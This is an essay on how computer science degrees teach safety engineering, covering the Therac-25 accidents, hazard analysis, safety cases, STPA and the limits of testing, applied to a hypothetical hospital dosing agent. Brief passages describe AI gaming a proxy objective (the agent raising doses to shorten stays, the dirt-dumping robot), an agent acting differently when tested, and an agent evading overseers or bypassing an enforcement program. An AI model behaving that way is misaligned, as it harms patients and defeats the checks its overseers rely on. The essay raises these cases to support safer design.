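# Teaching AI safety in computer science degrees: how professional norms shape which systems are built safely

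## What it means to judge whether a system is safe

AI safety is the study and practice of preventing harm from artificial intelligence. It covers failures that already happen, such as hospital software that underestimates how ill some patients are, and the possible loss of human control over far more capable systems. Many people who build AI learn to do so in computer science degrees. The safety teaching in those degrees, along with legal requirements and the expectations of employers and colleagues after graduation, may shape the systems the public uses, though researchers disagree about how much.

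A computer science degree can thoroughly teach students to make a given system work without teaching them to judge whether a kind of system can be built safely at all. Most of the vocabulary for that judgment comes from safety engineering, which developed around weapons, aircraft and power stations.

### Hazard, harm and risk

Harm is death, injury, damage or some other loss. A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm. If someone sets a hospital pump to ten times the right dose, the hazard exists from that moment, even if a nurse notices before any drug flows. Risk combines the severity of a possible harm with its probability.

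A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill, injure or cause serious damage. The US Department of Defense standard *System Safety* (2012), which engineers usually cite as MIL-STD-882E, gives similar definitions and a scale of severity. The top grade, "catastrophic", covers death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage and losses of $10 million or more.

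The standard also defines safety as freedom from conditions that can cause such losses. No aircraft or hospital strictly meets that definition, and in practice the department aims for "acceptable risk", which is risk that a designated authority is willing to accept without further measures. In this weaker and more useful sense, safety is an acceptably low risk of harm from a system in its setting. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) point out in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that engineers can inform the decision about what is acceptable but cannot settle it, because it is partly moral and political. The remaining engineering work is to manage hazards by finding them, evaluating them, and eliminating or controlling them, according to a definition by Nancy Leveson quoted in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025).

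### Reliability, security, ethics and alignment

A system is reliable if it does what its specification requires, but it can still be unsafe. For example, a program might calculate a drug dose from body weight exactly as specified, yet overdose patients whose kidneys clear the drug slowly because the specification omits kidney function. A system can also be unreliable but safe, like a lift that keeps halting at the ground floor with its doors open.

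*Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (2025) distinguishes security, which concerns adversaries, from safety, which concerns accidents, design flaws and other causes that involve no attacker. It is a security failure if an intruder on the hospital network raises an infusion pump's rate, and a safety failure if a nurse types 50 instead of 5.0 and the pump accepts it. Because the patient gets the same overdose either way, some safety engineers treat an attack as just another cause of a hazard.

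Ethics is broader than either, since a system can wrong people without injuring them. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) analyse what past disasters imply for AI in *Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC is a common score for a model's accuracy). They describe a model that helped allocate care to high-risk patients in the United States. It used each patient's healthcare costs as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Black patients spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated their needs. The developers had explicitly worried about bias but still missed this problem. The unfairness is an ethical fault even if nobody's health suffers, and it is also a safety failure when a patient goes without needed care.

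Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. An assistant that carries out a manager's order to empty beds by Friday is aligned with the manager, but it may send home people who needed to stay. Kroll and colleagues class alignment scores, along with benchmark results for fairness and robustness, as properties of a component. They argue that good scores are necessary for responsible design but do not establish that the whole system is safe. They also reject framing AI as a disaster in itself and studying risks from hypothetical future systems. Many AI safety researchers dispute that position, but the argument about components does not depend on it.

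### Professional norms and how they reach a system

A professional norm is a shared expectation about what competent members of an occupation do. Programmers, for instance, expect a colleague to test code before adding it to a shared product. The law enforces some norms by barring people from practice or making them pay for the damage they cause. Peers enforce others, as when a reviewer refuses untested code or a hiring panel rejects the person who wrote it. Engineers also follow norms out of habit, even when nobody is watching, because they no longer think of doing the job another way.

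Computing relies heavily on peers and habit to judge whether a system is safe. *Reshaping Undergraduate Computer Science Education in the Generative AI Era* (2026) notes that, unlike civil engineering, computer science has no widely accepted model in which a human professional is explicitly accountable for the work, and that this gap matters more as AI-generated code enters safety-critical systems.

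Norms can also lead people to judge an unsafe system safe. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger and found that an organisation can come to accept degraded equipment as normal when nothing visibly goes wrong. She called this the "normalization of deviance".

Factory machinery is an early example of a norm changing for the better. According to Kroll and colleagues, factory owners and machine designers at first blamed injuries on misuse by workers. By 1915, safety writers were advising designers to build machines so that the operator had to perform the protective act before work could continue. Once textbooks and courses teach a rule like that, students learn it as ordinary good design. At work they include a guard in their designs without being asked, so the machines are built with one.

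The teaching material for *CSCI 441*, a software engineering course at Fort Hays State University, distinguishes reliability from safety. Reliability concerns whether a system conforms to its specification, while safety concerns whether it causes damage, even if it conforms. A graduate who remembers this distinction might ask whether a dosing program could harm a child before asking whether it passes its tests. But the graduate might forget it, a manager might cut the extra week of analysis, or a hospital might buy the program for adults and then use it on the children's ward. The course material is evidence of what the university teaches, but showing that this teaching leads to safer systems would require separate evidence about what graduates, employers and buyers do.

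### Five questions about a kind of system

An engineer who wants to judge a kind of system before building it can start with five questions:

1. How bad is failure?
2. How much can the system do without approval?
3. Is its objective fully specified?
4. Can people check its behaviour before use?
5. Can people stop it and undo its effects?

A hypothetical drug-dosing aid for a hospital could come in three versions. Version (a) is a fixed table of rules that gives a dose for each combination of drug, weight and kidney function. Version (b) is a model trained on past patient records. It proposes a dose, which a clinician approves or changes. Version (c) is an AI agent, a program that takes actions by itself to pursue a goal. It places medication orders directly, and the hospital has set its goal as shortening patients' stays.

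The three versions barely differ in severity. A wrong dose of a strong drug can kill, so they all belong in the standard's top grade. Version (c) can go wrong in more ways, though, because it also decides when to order and for whom.

Approval separates them sharply, and here the military standard has a precedent. For software, engineers pair the severity of a hazard with the degree of control that the software has over it, and the pair determines how much analysis and testing the software needs. Smith (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, a conference presentation on the standard, sets out the categories of control:

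| Category | What the software can do |
|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment with no assured chance for anyone or anything to detect a fault and step in |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls such equipment but leaves time for an independent safeguard, or shows a warning on which an operator must act at once |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or supplies critical information, with several independent safeguards behind it |
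| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but no operator action is needed to avoid an accident |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over hazardous equipment and supplies no safety information |

Tran, Tran and Tran (2022) explain in *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems* that the more autonomy software has over hazardous functions, the more effort should go into assuring it. The categories come from weapons and vehicles and fit a hospital only by analogy. Even so, (a) and (b) would fall near category 3 if the clinician and the pharmacist really check each dose, and (c) would fall in category 1 or 2, depending on whether anyone has time to catch a bad order.

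A clinician who is supposed to check a system's recommendation may not really do so. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance from the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, describes automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. Clinicians may follow wrong advice, or fail to act because the system didn't prompt them. The bias grows under time pressure, and the agency thinks a clinician facing a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. Kroll and colleagues add that when such a check fails, people tend to blame the nurse who missed the error rather than the software that made it.

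Version (a) has no objective. People chose every output in the table, although they may have left out a case. Version (b) has a training target, perhaps to reproduce the doses that clinicians chose in the past, including their mistakes. The approving clinician can correct for the gap between that target and what the patient needs. Version (c) optimises length of stay as a proxy for recovery. It could shorten stays with heavier doses that suppress symptoms just long enough for a patient to pass the discharge check, and a relapse at home would not count against it. The care-allocation model went wrong in the same way, using cost as a proxy for need. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls building machines to optimise a fixed objective supplied by people the "standard model" of AI.

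Checking before use is easiest for the table. A pharmacist can read every row, and a test program can run through every combination. Developers could also apply formal verification, a machine-checkable proof that code meets its specification, which *Reshaping Undergraduate Computer Science Education in the Generative AI Era* suggests as one way around the lack of professional sign-off. Such a proof would establish reliability, but it would not reveal that the specification omits kidney function. For (b), developers can measure the average error on records that the model has not seen, but they cannot try every patient, and they have the least data on rare combinations of illness. Version (c) is even harder to check because its behaviour involves a series of actions and depends on how staff respond, and old records contain no responses to orders that the agent never placed.

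If (a) or (b) goes wrong, staff can withdraw it and return to calculating doses by hand. Switching off (c) does not cancel orders already in the pharmacy queue, and nobody can take back a drug that a patient has absorbed, though a few drugs have antidotes. A pump that blocks any dose above a set limit would make all three versions safer. Dulac and colleagues count such interlocks, along with removing the hazard, among the effective ways to design for safety, and rank redundancy among the least effective and most costly.

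### One model in two systems

Versions (b) and (c) may run on the same model. Suppose, for illustration, that the model proposes a dangerous dose once in 2,000 cases. If the clinician in (b) catches nine of every ten such errors, one patient in 20,000 receives a dangerous dose. In (c), which has no check, one patient in 2,000 does, before counting any errors that the length-of-stay goal adds. The risk differs tenfold even though the model is equally accurate in both versions. If the clinician in (b) is rushed on a night shift and catches only one error in ten, the rate rises to about one in 2,200, and most of the advantage over (c) is gone. An agent like (c) that could order only harmless supplements might well be safer than (b) in an emergency department.

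According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's successful record in a military tanker, the KC-46, was sufficient evidence for its use in the 737 MAX 8. That evidence did not transfer to the airliner, where the subsystem differed in key ways that pilots did not know about, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

The FDA also considers how an algorithm is used. It does not intend to enforce device requirements on certain software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events for a clinician to consider. The agency still oversees the same function when it predicts an event within the next 24 hours.

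Some kinds of system may fail the five questions however well engineers build them. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow concluded that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can foresee and where trouble in one part spreads quickly to others. He held that people should not build such systems if an accident would be extremely serious. Dulac and colleagues find this too pessimistic. Perrow considered only redundancy as a remedy, which does add complexity, but designers can instead simplify a system and loosen the links between its parts. Dulac and colleagues say air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately divided the sky into sectors with limited handovers and kept ample space between aircraft. Applying this approach to version (c) would mean letting the agent draft orders but having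 a pharmacist release them, which turns it back into something close to (b). On either view, the engineer is judging the design itself, and making the model more accurate would not resolve the objection.

### Whether training makes the difference

The thesis is that norms and training affect which systems engineers build safely. Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen (2026) support it in *Beyond Prompting*, where they call AI safety education a core competency. They found relatively few courses in Japan that explicitly combine teaching what AI can do with systematic safety evaluation. The thesis assumes that engineers often leave hazards in place because they do not see them or do not think it is their job to look for them. The care-allocation model fits this assumption, since its developers wanted to avoid bias but did not realize that cost was a poor measure of need.

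The rival thesis is that incentives and law determine whether systems are built safely, and education follows. Dulac and colleagues observe that safety is not the primary goal of most organisations, and that employees can do their jobs very reliably while compromising it. Before the loss of the shuttle Columbia, NASA gave shuttle staff screensavers that counted down to a launch deadline for the space station, even though its managers said safety came first. Challenger is a harder case for anyone who trusts training to prevent accidents, because a few engineers understood the danger of launching in the cold and warned of it repeatedly, but pressure at NASA and its contractor kept their warnings from stopping the launch.

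If training matters in its own right, graduates who have had it should make different design choices from colleagues who have not, at the same employer and under the same law. If the rival thesis is correct, practice should change when liability or rewards change, and syllabuses should change afterwards.

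## How safety-critical industries train engineers to judge a system

Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and railway signalling must show that a system is acceptably safe before anyone depends on it, and someone outside the project checks their reasoning. Most of computing lacks this professional norm, and computing students often first learn about it by studying a machine whose makers did not follow it.

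### The Therac-25 accidents

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada between June 1985 and January 1987. Three died from radiation sickness and three were severely injured, according to *Integrating Ethics Into a Computing Curriculum* (Huff and Brown, 2004). Its manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), was a state-owned company that mainly built nuclear reactors. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits and regulators' files.

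The machine treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons. For deeper tumours, it fired the beam at a metal target to produce X-rays. This required about 100 times as much beam current because a filter below the target absorbed most of the radiation. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. If the beam came on at X-ray strength with the turntable in the wrong position, it could deliver a lethal dose.

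Manufacturers had traditionally guarded against this hazard with electromechanical interlocks, which physically stop the beam from starting. The previous model, the Therac-20, had these interlocks, but AECL replaced many of them in the Therac-25 with software checks. One programmer had developed the software over several years, partly from older code. The company's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. Its analysts still estimated a 4 in a billion probability that the computer would select the wrong mode, without justifying the figure.

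In March 1986 the operator of a radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen within eight seconds. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the program checked for edits only during the first part of that time. Her correction therefore appeared on the screen and changed the turntable position, but the beam kept its X-ray settings. The console displayed "Malfunction 54" and a dose that was far too low, because the radiation had overwhelmed the sensors. Operators were used to harmless stoppages (a therapist at another clinic counted about 40 on some days), so she pressed the key to proceed and the machine fired again. The patient died five months later. He had been prescribed 180 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation, and later simulations suggested that he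 had received between 16,500 and 25,000.

A different fault caused the last accident, in Yakima, Washington. The program checked the turntable only if a certain variable was not zero. During set-up it kept adding one to this variable, which had a maximum value of 255. On every 256th pass the variable rolled over to zero and the program skipped the check, and the operator happened to press "set" during one of those passes.

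The Therac-20 had the same editing fault as the Therac-25. A physicist at the University of Chicago noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses whenever a new class of students began practising on it, and he traced the problem to the unusual ways they corrected entries. Nobody was hurt, because the protective circuits kept the beam off, but the same fault was lethal in the Therac-25. This is why Leveson and Turner call safety a quality of the system in which software runs, not of the software itself.

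AECL also had warnings that it did not follow up. After the first accident, in Marietta, Georgia, the hospital's physicist asked whether the machine could fire without spreading the beam, and the company's engineers told him it could not. After the second, in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL could not reproduce the fault but blamed a small switch. It redesigned the switch and claimed that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. The clinic's consultant and a Canadian regulator both asked for an independent sensor of the turntable's position, but AECL did not fit one. When the Yakima hospital reported an earlier injury, the company replied that its machine could not have caused it and that there had apparently been no similar cases. The hospital's staff believed this, partly because AECL had claimed such a large improvement in safety.

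Fritz Hager, the physicist at Tyler, found the editing fault by practising the operator's keystrokes until he was fast enough to trigger it. As its first remedy, AECL sent clinics a letter telling them to pull the cap off the cursor key and tape its contacts open. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the hazard. After the last accident, the regulators had AECL advise clinics to stop routine treatment, and the final repair plan included hardware interlocks.

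### What students learn from the case

The case suits teaching because Leveson and Turner documented it in such detail, including simplified code for the faulty routines. With funding from the US National Science Foundation, Huff and Brown added legal documents and interviews and published much of the material online for other teachers. They prefer a detailed historical case to the neater ones philosophers use, because students see people who had to decide with incomplete information and then see the results.

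Instructors at St. Olaf College stop the Therac-25 story after the second Tyler accident and ask students to plan a response as a software developer at AECL, the machine's manufacturer. The class then learns that a different race condition, a fault that depends on the timing of several processes, led to another death. A plan that only repaired the editing fault would not have prevented that death. At Stanford, *Lab: Therac-25 Case Study*, by Creel, Troccoli and Zelenski, is the last lab of a programming course. Students allocate responsibility for the deaths and discuss how to regulate high-stakes software.

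The case can also teach the wrong lesson if students remember only the race condition and not that the machine should have had interlocks. Leveson and Turner complain that most earlier accounts blamed a software error and stopped there. They consider the Therac-25 unusual in having coding errors at all, since most computer-related accidents come from omissions in the requirements. Huff and Brown add that it is anachronistic to blame the programmers for the race conditions, which people understood poorly in the 1970s, though they hold AECL responsible for many other safety errors. Even without understanding race conditions, engineers could have seen that the design let a single fault kill someone.

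### From hazards to requirements

Engineers in safety-critical industries start by looking for hazards. Notes for a software engineering course at Central Connecticut State University, which follow Ian Sommerville's widely used textbook *Software Engineering*, describe the usual steps. The team lists the hazards, estimates how likely and how severe each one is, traces its causes, and decides how to reduce the risk. Some risks are intolerable. The team must make others as low as reasonably practical given cost and schedule, and it can accept the rest. According to the notes, societies tend to become less willing to accept risk over time.

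The hypothetical agent in the previous section places medication orders by itself to shorten hospital stays. Its hazards include an active order above the safe dose for that patient, an order for the wrong patient, two drugs that interact, and a sedative that continues after the patient's kidneys have begun to fail. To trace causes, engineers can draw a fault tree, with the hazard or accident at the top and its possible causes below, joined by "and" or "or". For example, an overdose reaches the patient if the agent orders too much, and the pharmacist misses it, and the infusion pump's dose limit fails to block it.

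Suppose the agent makes such an error once in 2,000 orders, the pharmacist misses one in ten and the pump fails to block one in 100. If the three fail independently, multiplying these rates gives one overdose in 2 million orders. But if all three take the patient's weight from the same record, and one order in 50,000 relies on a weight wrong enough to cause an overdose, they can fail together, and the true rate is at least 40 times the calculated one. Brown University's *Safety-critical systems*, a lecture for computing students, warns of such hidden links between supposedly separate safeguards, including shared software libraries, power supplies and mistakes in the requirements.

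Engineers next turn the hazards into safety requirements, many of which state what must never happen. For example, the agent shall not release an order above the maximum dose for the patient's weight and kidney function. It shall not order certain drugs if the latest kidney test is more than a day old. It shall not be able to change the pump's limits. In *The Therac-25*, looking back after 30 years, Leveson (2017) attributes nearly all accidents involving software to flawed requirements. She thinks writing safety-critical software before identifying its safety requirements should count as malpractice.

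### Integrity levels

Engineers need a measure of how much confidence a requirement deserves. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, assigns each safety function one of four safety integrity levels (SILs). A safety function is a particular protective action, such as keeping the pump from exceeding a limit. The standard limits the probability that a function fails on each use if it is used no more than once a year, and the number of dangerous failures per hour if it is used more often or continuously.

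| Level | Probability of failure on demand (low demand) | Dangerous failures per hour (high or continuous demand) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

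Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, explains the low-demand column as a maximum number of failures. SIL 1 allows at most one dangerous failure in ten demands, and each level above it is ten times stricter, reaching one in 10,000 at SIL 4.

Medical devices have their own standards, but the scale is still useful for thinking about the pump. If the agent places 200 orders a day and gets one in 2,000 badly wrong, it produces a dangerous order every ten days. If the pharmacist catches nine in ten of those, the pump has to block one roughly every 100 days. That is more than once a year, so the hourly limits would apply. A better agent would reduce how often the pump has to block an order, but the pump would still need to be reliable enough to stop the dangerous orders that the pharmacist misses.

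IEC 61508 prescribes methods for specifying, designing and testing software, and recommends more rigorous methods at higher levels. It does not require engineers to prove that software meets these figures by counting failures. A SIL claimed for software is therefore largely a claim about how people developed it.

### Independent checks and the safety case

IEC 61508 also asks for more independent assessors as the potential harm increases, up to a separate organisation at the highest level. Clinics using the Therac-25 had no such assessment. When they asked for one, AECL's quality assurance manager told them that two outside experts had reviewed the software but that he could not name them. Leveson and Turner quote the medical physicist J. A. Rawlinson, who proposed that an independent panel analyse every new type of accelerator before hospitals use it.

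The results go into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The main claim might be that the agent is acceptably safe for ordering antibiotics on adult wards with a pharmacist on duty. Narrower claims support it, perhaps one for each hazard, and each of these rests on evidence, which might include test results, a review of the pump's circuits and records of how often pharmacists catch planted errors. The safety case covers only the stated use, so a hospital that moves the agent to the children's ward has no safety case for it there, even though the program is unchanged.

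A safety case can end up justifying a decision that people have already made. A British Nimrod military aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the people who prepared the safety case had generally assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the dangers that destroyed it. Reviewers can counter this by looking for reasons the system may be unsafe, but they need the time and authority to do so.

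Leveson prefers the rule used by SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme. The rule accepts only evidence that someone can verify by observation, measurement or test, so it excludes probabilities about future events. She reports that the Navy lost a submarine about every three years before the programme began in 1963, and that in the next 54 years it lost none that the programme covered. Submarines also changed in other ways over that period, so the record doesn't show what effect the rule had, but it does show that a navy can keep a working fleet under a strict safety regime for half a century.

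### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Fault trees work best when an accident starts with something failing. Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) because systems that depend on software can also cause harm when every part meets its specification. STPA treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a program, a person or a department, gives commands to a process and receives feedback about it.

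The analysis has four steps. The team first agrees which losses it wants to prevent and which hazards lead to them. It then draws the control structure, showing who or what commands whom and what information comes back. Next it looks for situations in which each command would be unsafe. Finally it works out how each unsafe control action could happen.

A command can be unsafe in four ways, all of which the ordering agent could exhibit:

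- It does not come when the patient needs it. The agent fails to stop a sedative as kidney function falls.
- It comes when it should not. The agent orders a blood thinner just before surgery.
- It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order. The agent orders a second dose before the first has worn off.
- It lasts too long or stops too soon. The agent ends an antibiotic on the day of discharge.

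Suppose nurses on a ward record doses at the end of a shift. The agent reads the record at noon, sees no painkiller listed, and orders one for a patient who had a dose at eleven. The agent followed its instructions, the nurses followed ward practice, and the database returned what it held. An analysis of each component separately would find no failure. A team using STPA would examine the feedback from the ward to the agent, notice the delay, and require the agent to treat a missing entry as meaning that it is unknown whether the patient had a dose.

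The same reasoning applies to the people who set goals. Hospital managers control the agent by telling it to shorten stays, and without reports of relapses at home, they cannot know that the instruction is doing harm.

### What testing can establish

Developers often cite a long run of successful tests as evidence of safety. Engineers can calculate how strong this evidence is. Suppose a system fails on each trial with the same unknown probability p, and the trials are independent and represent real use. The chance of no failures in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

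So 100 clean trials show only that the failure rate is probably below about 3%. To claim fewer than one failure in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 clean trials. A single failure raises the number to about 47,000. Even that claim may be too weak, because at 200 orders a day, an agent with that failure rate would make a dangerous mistake every 50 days. Showing that it does so less than once in ten years would take about 2.2 million clean trials.

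The same calculation works for hours of operation. Designers of flight controls have aimed for about one failure per billion hours. Demonstrating that rate by testing would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli (1993) made this argument at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, using a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, one copy of the system would run for about 1.14 million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would still be 114 years.

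They also considered whether developers could save time by fixing bugs and extrapolating from the improvement. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, it would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Writing several versions of a program and letting them vote does not solve the problem either, because the reliability calculation assumes that the versions fail independently, and nobody can test that assumption at such low failure rates.

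Littlewood likewise concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that science can justify only fairly modest claims about reliability. Such claims can still be useful. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Standards have to suit every case, so they are unlikely to require this, and engineers who only follow the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. Butler and Finelli's own figures also suggest that quantifying reliability is sometimes practical. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait drops to 16 days.

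Leveson is more sceptical. She writes that in every accident involving software that she has investigated or read about, someone had used a probabilistic risk assessment to convince decision makers that the accident could not happen. She mainly objects to numbers that people assign to design flaws without evidence, as AECL did in 1983. Her objection is weaker against a rate measured over 30,000 realistic trials, as long as everyone remembers which conditions the trials covered. Neither position supports treating a few thousand passed tests as proof that a machine doesn't need interlocks.

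### What changes with learned systems

Developers usually train a model because they cannot write down the correct output for every input. They can require that the ordering agent never exceed a maximum dose, but they cannot specify the right response to every note a doctor might type. Ordinary verification starts from a specification, which is missing for much of the system's behaviour. Testers may disagree about whether a given output is a failure, in which case they cannot get a definite count of failures.

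The inputs also change. A new drug arrives, the hospital takes over a clinic with older patients, or doctors start writing their notes differently because they know the agent reads them. Butler and Finelli note that reliability is harder still to estimate if the probability of failure varies over time. Updating the model causes another problem, because the clean trials tested the old version. Developers have to argue that the two versions are similar enough for the old results to count, or start the trials again.

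The requirement that trials be representative is hard to meet when a system's uses are open-ended. A dosing table has a finite set of inputs, but a general-purpose model might both order drugs and draft discharge letters. Staff will also find uses that its developers never considered and so could not sample in a trial. If an agent could also tell a test from real work and behave differently, its test results would be poor evidence even for familiar tasks.

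Several researchers nevertheless think that safety engineering can transfer to AI. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Roel Dobbe draws seven lessons for AI from Leveson's work. He argues that choices about the model cannot by themselves make an AI system safe, because hazards also arise from its users, its setting and the institutions around it. He returned to this argument in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, his 2025 response to the International AI Safety Report.

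For *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm* (2023), Shalaleh Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 industry practitioners about how they manage the social and ethical risks of machine learning. They also introduced the practitioners to STPA and to failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers go through components one at a time and work out the effects of each failure. The interviews suggested that the two methods could give structure to disjointed and inconsistent work, but would be hard to fit into the industry's fast pace. In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), Rismani and colleagues tried both methods on text-to-image systems. They found hazards in data preparation, in the connections between models and in how people used the product, many of which an evaluation of the model alone would have missed.

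In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), Simon Mylius applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent that might try to evade its overseers. He derived a list of unsafe control actions and found possible causes of harm that a less structured analysis could overlook. These studies show that the methods find additional hazards, but none compares accidents in systems developed with and without them.

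Critics of applying safety engineering to AI object that its methods assume a bounded system. An analyst can draw the control structure of a radiation machine because it has a known purpose, a known set of operators and a fixed list of commands. The developer of a general-purpose model knows none of these things for most of its customers' uses. An agent that can write and run its own code has no fixed list of commands, so an analyst can't check them all one by one.

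One approach is to limit the safety claim to the application and leave out the general model. A hospital can write a safety case for an AI agent that orders antibiotics on adult wards, just as a pump maker can write one for a pump that runs on an ordinary processor. Engineers can also create a boundary by restricting the agent to ten types of order and passing each order through a separate program that enforces dose limits. They then analyse that program and the ten types of order, whatever happens inside the model.

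Both replies work well for the hospital and less well for the company that trains the model. Some harms, such as helping a stranger to make a weapon, can occur in any application, so the hospital's safety case does not cover them. The boundary also fails if an agent has open internet access and can get around the separate program, because the agent is then no longer limited to the ten types of order. The method is still useful in that case, because it shows that the developers have no adequate basis for claiming the system is safe.

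### Where computing students meet this material

Most computing students who encounter these ideas do so briefly, in a software engineering course. Sommerville's textbook has a chapter on safety engineering, and the CCSU notes cover fault trees, "shall not" requirements and formal verification. The notes' section on AI explains how engineers might use language models to brainstorm hazards or draft requirements, and warns that the output may be generic or wrong. It does not explain how to analyse a product that contains an AI model.

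The Brown lecture tells students that a system can work without being safe, and that they should assume it is unsafe unless someone has engineered it for safety. Students then list the ways an electric scooter might fail, and work out how to avoid the faults, detect them and fall back to something safe. The lecture mentions the safety case without explaining it. It describes itself as only a starting point, and says that anyone who does this work in practice should apply an established standard within a development culture focused on safety.

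These courses teach the distinction students need to judge a kind of system. But a student who analyses a scooter for an hour gets little practice in deciding that a design should not go ahead. Leveson and Turner held that safety-critical work requires more training and experience than other software does. In 2017, Leveson was still calling for computing practitioners to be better educated in engineering for safety.

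Specialist degrees offer more of this training. The University of York in England teaches a master's degree in safety-critical systems engineering, and its researchers have also extended the safety case to machine learning. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, Richard Hawkins and colleagues (2021) start from the hazards of the whole system, derive requirements for the model and its training data, and collect the evidence into an argument. Students on such courses have usually chosen safety as a career, and people who build chatbots or hospital scheduling programs are much less likely to have taken one.

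The safety practices an engineer learns after graduation may depend more on the industry they join than on how dangerous the program is. A chart by PR electronics, a maker of industrial signal equipment, lists separate standards for machinery, cars, medical devices, railways and process plants. Leveson and Turner noted in 1993 that military standards required a log of hazards in safety-critical projects, while civilian firms kept one less often. The US Air Force also required its contractors to tell users about hazards and past failures. Leveson reports that developers of safety-critical software still too often use practices better suited to websites, and that some people promote doing so.

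Suppose a programmer writes the code that calculates a chemotherapy dose inside an infusion pump, and a hospital pharmacist writes a spreadsheet that calculates the same dose. An error in either could kill the patient. The programmer works under medical-device standards and must maintain a list of hazards, which an assessor will ask about. The pharmacist may have only a colleague who glances at the formulas. A software company that starts selling an ordering agent to hospitals can bring similarly informal norms with it, because its engineers learned their trade on products where a mistake led to a refund or a quick fix the next morning.

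## What AI textbooks teach about objectives and safety

A computing student may spend an hour analysing hazards in a software engineering course and a whole semester with an AI textbook. Most of what the textbook teaches about safety is implicit. Students learn what to aim for from its definition of a good system. Its exercises usually supply the goal, such as finding the shortest route between two cities, so students practise reaching goals far more often than they question them. Chapter order also matters, because a teacher who runs out of time will probably skip the last chapters.

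The best-known AI textbook is Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Its website lists more than 1,400 schools that have used it. The main discussion of ethics and safety is in chapter 27 of 28. Russell and Norvig expect each chapter to take about a week of lectures, or two semesters for the whole book, and they suggest that teachers with only one semester select chapters.

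### Four editions of one definition

In the first edition of their textbook (1995), Russell and Norvig defined an ideal rational agent as one that takes whatever action is expected to maximise its performance measure, given what it has perceived and already knows. An agent is anything that perceives and acts, and the performance measure is the designer's criterion for success. Every later edition keeps this definition almost unchanged.

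By the second edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (2003), Russell and Norvig were warning students that a performance measure can reward the wrong behavior. A cleaning robot that scores points for the dirt it collects can raise its score by dumping the dirt and collecting it again. Russell and Norvig advised designers to measure the result they want, such as a clean floor. The advice is sound, but it treats a bad objective as a mistake that a careful designer can avoid in advance.

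| Edition | What a good agent does | Where the contents list risk or safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Maximises a given performance measure | A section of the last chapter, on what happens if AI succeeds |
| 2003 | The same | A section on ethics and risks in chapter 26, and one on success at the end of chapter 27 |
| 2010 | The same | The same two sections |
| 2020 | Maximises a measure that it may have to learn about | Sections on risks and benefits (chapter 1) and unknown preferences (chapter 16), and a chapter on philosophy, ethics and safety (27) |

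In the third edition, Russell and Norvig gave the two sections a total of about eight pages, at the end of a main text of roughly 1,050 pages. They took the subject seriously there, and even considered whether AI could end the human race. But a student could read every chapter on search, planning and learning without reaching that discussion.

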